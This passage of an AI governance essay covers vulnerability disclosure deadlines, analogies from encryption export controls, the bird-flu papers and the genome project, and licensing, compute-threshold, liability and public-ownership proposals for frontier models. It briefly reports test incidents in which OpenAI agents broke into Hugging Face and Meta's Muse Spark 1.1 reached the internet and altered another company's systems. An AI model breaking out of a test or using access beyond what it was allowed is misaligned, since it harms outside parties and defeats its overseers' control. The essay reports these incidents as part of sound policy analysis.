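Project Zero's longer record is more reliable. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a repair, so it counts 95.5% as repaired in time. Between February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day extension, and July 2025, makers repaired 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. These figures exclude flaws that makers refused to repair. There were 14 of these among the 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021, according to Schoen (2022).

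The deadline probably caused some of this speed. One software maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. But makers were getting better at updates anyway, and Project Zero admits that some prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

Makers had good reason to take the deadline seriously, since the team had granted only 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

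Users can also remain unprotected after a repair is finished in time. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip maker has finished a repair but the phone makers that use its chips haven't yet added it to their own updates. The 95.5% figure covers only the first of these steps.

The practice carries over to AI less well than it seems to. A researcher who finds a flaw wants to publish it, while the maker wants more time, so the researcher can hold the maker to a deadline. A frontier developer owns its model and usually earns more by keeping it closed, so nobody who wants to publish the model controls it.

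Publishing a flaw is also less dangerous than publishing a model. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws hardly helps attackers, because they usually need several flaws and a lot of further work to build a reliable attack. Attackers who had the weights of a strong hacking model could use it to do much of that work. A developer that published such weights on day 90, even if the repairs were unfinished, would therefore take a much bigger risk than Project Zero does.

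Project Zero's experience is also evidence against lists of trusted partners. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early with other affected organisations, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Hosted access reduces the risk of leaks for AI models, but the choice of partners in 2026 was no more consistent.

### How AI strains the deadline

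Landolt and colleagues set out three assumptions that the 90-day practice depends on, and AI weakens all of them. The practice assumes that attackers don't already know the flaw, that the maker can repair it before anyone else finds it, and that users can install the repair before attackers use it to work out the flaw.

Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux operating system, shows what happens when the second assumption fails. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. The Decoder reports that other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

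Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this kind of rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. If someone else would find a given flaw after a year on average, at a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery is 22% during a 90-day embargo and 8% during a 30-day one. If AI cuts the average to 90 days, the chances rise to 63% and 28%, so the longer embargo would fail more often than it succeeds.

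The third assumption also barely holds now. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) recommends assuming that attackers need no time to turn a repair into an attack, though this is only an approximation. Silvanovich's team, Project Zero, now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. In November it therefore dropped both the 14-day extension and the extra 30 days after a repair. With a few exceptions, such as flaws that attackers are already using, it will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

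Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unrepaired flaws. They also warned that a very short deadline might lead companies to fix minor flaws before serious ones that somebody else had reported, and that some companies might decide they could never meet it and stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change because of these objections. The last one is a useful warning for anyone who sets a very short defender-first window.

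Anthropic plans to publish flaws sooner. For those it reports from January 2027, it will aim to publish the serious ones after 30 days and the rest after 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and longer adjustments for unusually difficult repairs. But Anthropic missed its old deadline for some serious flaws. In November, more than 90 days after reporting them, it still hadn't published them and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

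The shorter deadlines are reasonable if attackers are likely to find the flaws anyway, but they don't increase the number of people available to repair them. Project Zero published 95 unrepaired flaws in about eleven years. On 2 November, Anthropic's list alone contained 4,458 reported flaws with no known repair. Many were recent or minor, but publishing even a few hundred at once would be much riskier than publishing one after an occasional missed deadline, which is the situation Project Zero based its argument on.

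### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. After the Second World War the US government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed an export licence that named the product and the foreign customer. The State Department decided on licences on the advice of the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

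*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces how the government relaxed the export rules in stages during the 1990s.

| Date | Key length companies could export in ordinary products | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved encryption methods only |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits | A promise to develop products with key recovery within two years |
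| Late 1998 | 56 bits | A one-time government review |
| January 2000 | Any length | A one-time review, with tighter rules for sales to governments |

Key recovery means keeping a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted it, and the government gave up on requiring it.

Each stage came too late to be of much use. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government freed 56-bit exports two months later. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost hardly any more to provide.

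The government also staged access by type of customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, banks got easier access to strong encryption in 1997, followed by insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 1998. The rules announced in September 1999 extended it to nearly all private customers outside seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. This resembles the 2026 lists of trusted partners, but the encryption customers were buying a product that only protected them.

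Foreign companies had meanwhile filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development was still spreading to new countries. The survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). That count doesn't show how many of the products were any good, but a foreign bank needed only one good product. The munitions law didn't require officials to consider whether a customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

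Free software was even harder to control. Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. MIT Press printed the code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government didn't challenge the publication. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for over a year before dropping the case. The government changed the rules before the courts could settle whether publishing such code online was protected speech, which is one reason the legal status of model weights is still unclear.

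Diffie and Landau judge that the export controls limited the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. Their judgement is credible because both favoured freer exports. The controls held while governments were nearly the only customers and the US dominated the computer industry. They collapsed once the internet created a mass market and the government itself wanted strong commercial products.

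The policy also harmed Americans. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so customers at home often got the weaker one. Fifteen years after the rules changed, servers and browsers still supported some of those weak options to stay compatible with old software.

In 2015, attackers could still exploit weak encryption that dated from old US export rules. Those rules had limited public keys to 512 bits, though public keys have to be longer than secret keys for the same security. In an attack called FREAK, someone who controlled part of the network could trick many browsers into accepting one of these short keys, break it and change what passed over the connection. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that an outside server used by an Australian state's online voting system was vulnerable to FREAK, which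 researchers had announced less than two weeks before the election began.

A related attack, Logjam, threatened 8.4% of the million most popular websites, according to *The problem of popular primes* (2016). *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found over a million mail servers that still offered a 512-bit export option. Nobody knows how many of these exposed systems attackers broke into.

The comparison with encryption makes restrictions on AI look worse than they deserve. Encryption protects the people who use it, and the government limited it mainly to make them easier to spy on. A strong hacking model also protects some of its users, but others will use it to attack hospitals. Restricting AI could still leave weak technology in use, as the limits on encryption did. If a release schedule gives hospitals only a weak open model for several years, they may build it into equipment that still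 depends on it long after a better one is available.

### The bird-flu papers

A dangerous biological method is harder to defend against once published than a software flaw, because people cannot be patched the way software can. *Thoughts on open source AI* acknowledges that, for this reason, some risks from open models may resemble those in biology more than those in software.

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. The teams wanted to learn whether it could come to spread easily between people, and which mutations health officials should look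 for in birds.

Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team sent its to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider the cuts if the government set up a way for legitimate scientists to get the missing details.

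The government never managed to do so. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories and health agencies qualified, hold the details securely and stop recipients from passing them on. American laws on exports and freedom of information added to the difficulty. Foreign governments also had a claim, since countries with outbreaks had supplied virus samples and expected to share in the results.

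Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a further delay, partly because nobody could set up controlled access quickly. In March the US board reviewed revised versions of both papers and new evidence about the risks and benefits, then reversed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the dispute kept the details out of print for about five and six months after the board advised cutting them.

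Flu scientists also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. They ended the pause a year later, when they judged that enough governments had decided how to regulate the work. They had good reasons to extend it, but the original end date was a poor guide to how long the pause would last.

Nobody measured whether the delay prevented any harm or how much it slowed useful research. The delay couldn't have kept the basic finding secret, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta three months before the board gave its advice. No known attack has used either paper, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people had the skill and equipment to repeat the experiments.

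The failure to set up controlled access is most relevant to AI. The missing details were text, so any approved reader could have copied them. Hosted access gives users no weights to copy, and OpenAI arranged it for GPT-5.6 within days. It therefore solves much of the problem that the flu scientists could not, though somebody still has to choose the users.

Restricting access stops helping once the weights are openly released. Vetted download, in which approved researchers receive the weights, has the same weakness as sending flu scientists the missing pages. The case of the two flu papers also shows why anyone planning a staged release should arrange access before announcing that something is too dangerous to publish. In 2012 the world's flu laboratories waited for an access system that nobody had designed, and then the full papers were published for everyone.

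### The human genome

The human genome shows the harm of restricting information that was useful and posed little immediate danger. In February 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would post any assembled stretch longer than about 1,000 DNA letters online within 24 hours. Anyone could use the data for any purpose, and the laboratories gave up the chance to study their own results first. The main funders supported the rule, so laboratories had a strong reason to follow it.

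Celera, a company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public project and sell access to the results. When it published its draft in 2001, academics could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute them. Anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera's control of a gene ended when the public project posted its own sequence of that gene, which took two years at most.

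The economist Heidi Williams used this overlap to measure the effect of the restrictions. In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, she compared 1,682 genes that were available only under Celera's terms in 2001 with genes that were already public. For each gene, she counted later scientific papers and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test. She estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

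The public project might have sequenced the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's terms look more harmful than they were. So Williams compared genes that the two sides had sequenced in the same year, and followed individual genes as they moved into the public domain. She still found a loss, and it was surprisingly persistent. Genes that had been restricted for only a year or two were still behind several years later.

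Her estimate doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from the company led the public project to move its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. Getting every gene two years earlier could easily be worth more than the research lost on 1,682 of them.

The type of restriction also matters. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found that patents on human genes had, on average, no noticeable effect on follow-on research. A patent holder has to publish the sequence, and scientists may have ignored many of the patents. Celera controlled its data by contract, so people who wanted to build a product had to negotiate with the company first. Closed weights are more restrictive than gene patents or Celera's contracts, because even academics can't look at them.

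The 20 to 30% figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI. A gene doesn't change, so research that nobody starts in 2001 may leave a gap for years, whereas research on a closed model may simply move to the next open one. But the estimate is evidence against the idea that a short restriction does no harm after it ends, as is the growth in citations after Bell opened its patents. A developer should need a good reason to delay opening a model that adds little danger, even by a year.

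### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Case | Few substitutes | A fix people could deploy | A trusted gatekeeper | A credible end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws before AI discovery | Usually, for 90 days | Yes, though many users were slow | Largely | Yes |
| Encryption exports | At first, but not by the late 1990s | None | No, because the NSA gained from weak encryption | No |
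| Bird-flu papers | Yes, for a time | Only partly, through vaccines and monitoring | Nobody set one up | No |
| Celera's genome data | No, because the public project was catching up | None needed | Not for commercial users | Yes, because a rival was about to publish |
| Frontier AI | For a few months | For some software, but for little else | Disputed | Rarely |

Software disclosure came closest to meeting all four conditions, and it has the best record. In Celera's case, a rival's release of a substitute ended the restriction but harmed nobody, because the data weren't dangerous. A similar release would end Heron's defender-first window too early for many water utilities.

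Frontier AI meets the first condition only briefly, since open models trail closed ones at hacking by months. Competing closed models arrive even closer together. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, describes three days in early September when OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability and Google limited Gemini Cyber to vetted defenders. Both models had restrictions, so an ordinary criminal couldn't download one as a substitute for the other. But a delay by one company protects less when several others have built similar models, any of which could be stolen.

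Whether anyone can deploy a fix depends on who controls the software. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses in spring 2026, customers used its Opus 4.7 model to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers repairing their own code. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software had repaired far fewer. For biological weapons, the nearest equivalents to a repair, such as vaccines, take much longer to put in place, so a 90-day delay would do very little.

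The gatekeepers of 2026 have better tools than the flu scientists had but haven't earned much more trust. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic's public list partly answers this objection by including a cryptographic hash for each of 7,349 findings, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details it publishes. The hashes don't show whether a finding was serious or whether the right people heard about it in time.

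Anthropic's Glasswing partners also worked under limits on what they could share. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent danger. Anthropic loosened the limits amid pressure from lawmakers and others who worried about smaller organisations, according to Quartz (2026). That was the right decision, because a hospital outside the programme can't fix a flaw that its supplier isn't allowed to tell it about.

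A credible end date is the easiest condition for developers to meet, but few meet it. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 on the date it had set, xAI missed its date for opening Grok 3, and the American arrangements of 2026 set no date for opening any weights. A firm date can suit a model like Heron, because people can repair the flaws it finds. If a model could help someone make a more dangerous flu virus, attackers would learn from a firm date only when they could get the weights.

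## Licences and legal limits on powerful AI

The American arrangements of 2026 had no published criteria and no right of appeal, and a company could in theory decline to take part. A law could set the criteria in advance, let companies challenge decisions, and make participation compulsory. It could also restrict what a company builds, which a release schedule can't do.

### From the threshold to the penalty

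Suppose Heron's developer works under a licensing law. Before training, it estimates how much computing power it will use. The estimate is above the legal threshold, so the developer must register the project and describe how it will protect the weights. During training, it reports test results and serious incidents.

When Heron is finished, the regulator's staff or an approved outside evaluator tries to misuse it and finds that Heron can break into water utilities. The regulator then attaches conditions to the licence. The developer may give hosted access to 30 utilities, must add filters before a public launch, and may not publish the weights without a second test. If the developer breaks a condition, the regulator can fine it, order it to withdraw Heron, or forbid it to release its next model.

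The law can require permission before training, before release, or both. A licence to train covers dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the regulator must decide before there is a model to examine, so it has to rely on something known in advance, usually computing power. A licence to release lets testers examine the finished model, and for open weights it is also the regulator's last chance to intervene.

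### Regulated source

An ordinary licence lets each approved company keep its own secrets. Under a proposal called regulated source, a public regulator would publish standards for how organisations may use AI and how they must behave. Organisations that met the standards would have to share their code and other technical knowledge with each other, but not with anyone else. A company would then gain less from being first, which should discourage racing.

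The International Atomic Energy Agency is the nearest existing model for regulated source. It inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power peacefully, but it lacks the central power in regulated source, which is to make a private company hand its technology to others.

One critic objected that regulated source would be more centralised than closed development because people would need permission. Closed development lets anyone write AI code and decide whether to share it. The proposer replied that every approved organisation would get each advance, so AI would spread more widely among competent developers than it does now. The proposer admitted that this would fail if the regulator set standards that only a few companies could meet, and wanted the regulator to support new entrants.

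The critic counts the people allowed to build, while the author counts those who have the best technology. If the regulator approved forty organisations, the number with the best model could rise from one to forty, but everyone else would lose the right to try. The author's reply therefore works only if approval is fairly easy to get. When the critic also called the scheme nationalisation in practice, the author answered that professional and civil-society bodies could help run the regulator, and that the regulator could allow more profit in harmless uses.

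Money is a bigger difficulty, because a company that must give its model to 39 rivals has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing it unless the rivals pay. The regulator would have to set the price. Giving the weights to all 40 organisations would also multiply the risk of a leak.

### Access tiers with a ceiling

Toh and Jain (2026) also want public bodies to decide who gets powerful AI, but they would not make sharing compulsory. Under their *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, regulators would assign each system to one of three tiers.

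| Tier | Purpose | Conditions for users | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Teaching people about AI | None, and users may stay anonymous | Open |
| Exploration | Research, development and business | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations only, with full records of use | Not public |

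The regulator would rate a system's capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and proven safety, then place the system in the highest tier that any of these ratings gives. If Heron rates as a frontier system for capability but only as an exploration system for autonomy, it goes in the frontier tier, even if its developer calls it a teaching tool. The rule would also cover a small, cheap model built to design viruses, which a threshold based on computing power would miss.

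Toh and Jain set a ceiling on capability and autonomy above the frontier tier, and nobody may build or deploy a system that exceeds it. They put the ceiling at the point where people could no longer keep effective control, but give no number or test for finding that point. This is a serious gap because the ceiling is the only part of the scheme that limits what companies may build.

Under a strict regulator, the safety rating could also push even teaching models out of the open tier. If testers show that users can remove a system's safeguards, the regulator may move it up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Users can remove the refusals from almost any downloadable model. The regulator would do better to assess what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

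Toh and Jain do not promise that frontier weights will ever be opened. They want to define the frontier tier using tests for dangerous abilities, so Heron could stay in it long after newer models had overtaken it. That protects the utilities better than a distance trigger would, but it leaves hospitals and universities dependent on the developer. They accept that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands and that some developers abroad will publish weights anyway.

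### The law in Europe, California and New York

Existing laws mostly impose duties on developers rather than restrict who may use their models. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act. It requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

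The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

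Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or the information for businesses, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Llama's licence would not qualify because it has special terms for the largest companies. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. This limit is sensible, since opening a weak model does little harm.

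Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Heron's daily revenue at $40 million a month.

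New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can stop a company from releasing a model. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) counts Illinois as a third state moving towards the same baseline. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI, which wants Congress to adopt that baseline nationally and then override state laws on the same risks.

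### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

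In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint of the same name, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule constrains companies least when the tester is busiest. Giving the tester a short extension would be safer than granting permission automatically. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws years before CAISI has working methods, leaving no effective rules in the meantime. The blueprint's duty to report incidents is also poorly suited to open-weight models, because a developer can't see what happens on other people's machines.

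OpenAI's rule for government purchasing would also affect foreign developers. Federal agencies would have to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give a developer such as Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it wanted government customers, although it wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading its Kimi model.

Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published a stricter framework. It covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of it. An agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that the assessments found posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer,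 forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one option, it would have to go to court first.

Khan compares this to aviation regulation, but it is more like grounding an aircraft than certifying one before it flies, because the framework doesn't require prior approval for each release. Much of the evidence comes from regular reports or from documents that developers publish at launch. Grounding works for hosted models, but if Heron's weights were already public, the agency could only punish the developer and hold back its next model.

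*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | None |
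| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None, though the test is compulsory |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency can block models after listed violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The regulator can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block models that seem too dangerous |

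The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and it would have models tested before internal use as well as public release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. That could stop dangerous systems before anyone has weights to publish. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait given how fast models are improving.

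The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, rather than license them. It would also pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the Act would criminalise AI that already exists. A list of traits avoids the weaknesses of a computing threshold, and a ban meant to prevent superintelligence has to cover the systems that come before it. But planning, writing code and using other programs are also useful in ordinary products, so a ban on such traits must set a measurable level at which they become illegal. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

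The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* offers companies a trade, whereas the proposals above all add restrictions. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. They would get this protection if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

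This is the only one of these American proposals that would give a company a reason to open its weights. The company would have to value cooperation more than the income it lost, which for Heron was $20 million a month. Congress would also have to define "capable", or laboratories would meet the schedule with models nobody wanted. A company that kept its protection whenever a model failed the evaluation might not try very hard to pass.

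### Why a computing threshold misses strong models

A regulator can use its powers only on the models that the law covers. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based only on that threshold could miss strong models. Anthropic had backed SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

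California counts the later stages of training as well as the first, but its threshold can still miss capable models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures already include those stages. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If so, California's rule covers Anthropic's largest models but misses Opus 4.6, which could already find security flaws in Firefox.

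McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim is hard to check, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish says Anthropic doesn't know how much computing power other developers use.

Better training methods will widen the gap because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, as Heim and Koessler (2024) warned in *Training Compute Thresholds*. If methods improve threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only 10²⁵ after about 25 months. The law would then have to lower its threshold tenfold to keep covering the same abilities.

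The number of models covered is a reason to raise the threshold instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. No single threshold can both fall as dangerous abilities require less compute and stay high enough that testers can examine every covered model.

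Developers have suggested measuring the model instead of the computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees value in the measure but notes that it ignores later training. Under a limit on pretraining loss alone, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro would probably have counted as nearly the same model, although later training had made K3.1 Pro far better at hacking.

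The European Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵. Third Way, an American think tank, would define frontier models by both training volume and capability. The 10²⁵ threshold is probably best used to decide which developers must run a fairly cheap set of tests for hacking and biological dangers. Only models that showed strong capabilities in those tests would need months of expert examination. Regulators could then keep a low threshold without treating 300 models like Heron.

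### Incumbents and small developers

Large companies can use regulation to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said closer scrutiny of open models could have this effect, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). When Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have powers to block dangerous models, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

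The size limits in Anthropic's proposal count against that accusation. The rules would apply only above 10²⁵ calculations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. McCandlish thinks the lower computing threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains its models more efficiently. Such limits matter for small firms because a $5 million evaluation would take 1% of the income of a company earning $500 million, but half the income of one earning $10 million.

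Capture is more likely in the technical standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of dangerous progress with the companies it will measure. Khan argues that when a neutral law relies on benchmarks written by industry, industry in effect sets the rules. The government needs the companies' expertise, but it can publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself. Khan adds that because the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, government staff could test the models themselves, which would avoid creating a market of auditors who depend on the companies for fees.

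Rules could also shut out open models without mentioning them. If every developer had to be able to withdraw its model, nobody could legally publish the weights of even a harmless one. A fairer rule would limit how dangerous a model could be once altered and let the developer decide how to meet that limit. Developers of open models should still have to test them against it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which makes testing more urgent.

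The size limits also leave a gap, because a start-up could cheaply fine-tune a downloaded model into a better hacking tool and stay below every threshold. Criminals would ignore a licensing law, but an honest start-up might not realise how dangerous its model was. The government could offer small developers a free test before they publish weights, and require the test only for models that specialise in hacking or biology.

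### Liability instead of permission

Some of these problems would disappear if governments let developers release what they liked and made them pay for any harm their models caused. A liability rule needs no computing threshold and costs a small developer little unless something goes wrong. It also uses what developers know about their own models. Companies would find it harder to capture many separate courts than one regulator.

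But a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose publishing a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but a company worth $2 billion has an expected loss of only $20 million, so it would publish for a profit of $30 million. A foreign developer with no American assets might risk almost nothing. Khan makes the more basic point that paying damages doesn't undo a catastrophe.

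Open weights also make it hard to decide who is responsible. If a stranger removes Heron's refusals and a criminal uses the altered copy, the developer will blame both. Courts could hold the developer liable for harm that reasonable testing of altered copies would have revealed. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, but a criminal intends the attack, so such cases need a separate rule.

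OpenAI and Anthropic would both keep liability alongside regulation. OpenAI opposes blanket exemptions, and Anthropic says that obeying federal rules shouldn't protect a company from claims under state law. A government that relied on liability alone would have to make developers insure against damage they couldn't afford to pay for. Insurers would probably want much the same tests as a regulator before setting a price, and they could refuse to cover a model like Heron at all.

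## AI systems under partly public ownership or control

Licences and liability rules leave a powerful model with the company that built it and are meant to change how that company behaves. A government could instead build its own model, regulate a private developer as a utility, take shares in one, or own a model jointly with other states. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Allen Lab, uses "public AI" for both public provision and utility-style regulation, although the two put different people in charge.

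| Model | Who pays | Who owns the weights | Who sets access | Who takes the profit | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | Taxpayers, perhaps with user fees | A public body | The public body | The public, if there is any | The legislature, until the weights are published |
| Regulated utility | Investors and customers | The company | The company, under a regulator's rules | Shareholders, up to a limit | The regulator |
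| Government shareholding | Investors, and the state if it buys its shares | The company | Managers who answer to shareholders | All shareholders, including the state | A majority of votes, or the state under its ordinary legal powers |
| Consortium of states | Member states and other investors | The consortium | A board on which states vote | Members, usually in proportion to investment | The board, and sometimes individual members |

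### Apertus, a Swiss public option

A public option competes with private firms without replacing them. The clearest example is Apertus, a family of language models that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The body that oversees the two universities gave the wider programme behind Apertus about 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, and the state had already paid for the supercomputer. Training took roughly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $18 million at $3 per chip-hour.

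*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers, including pages that remained in older copies of the web. They also skipped some tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, which keeps it from memorizing passages.

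The results for the chat versions show how Apertus compared with other models of its time.

| Model | Openness | General knowledge | General knowledge in many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Weights, data and code | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI | Weights, data and code | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta | Weights | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, from Alibaba | Weights | 86.6% | 77.7% |

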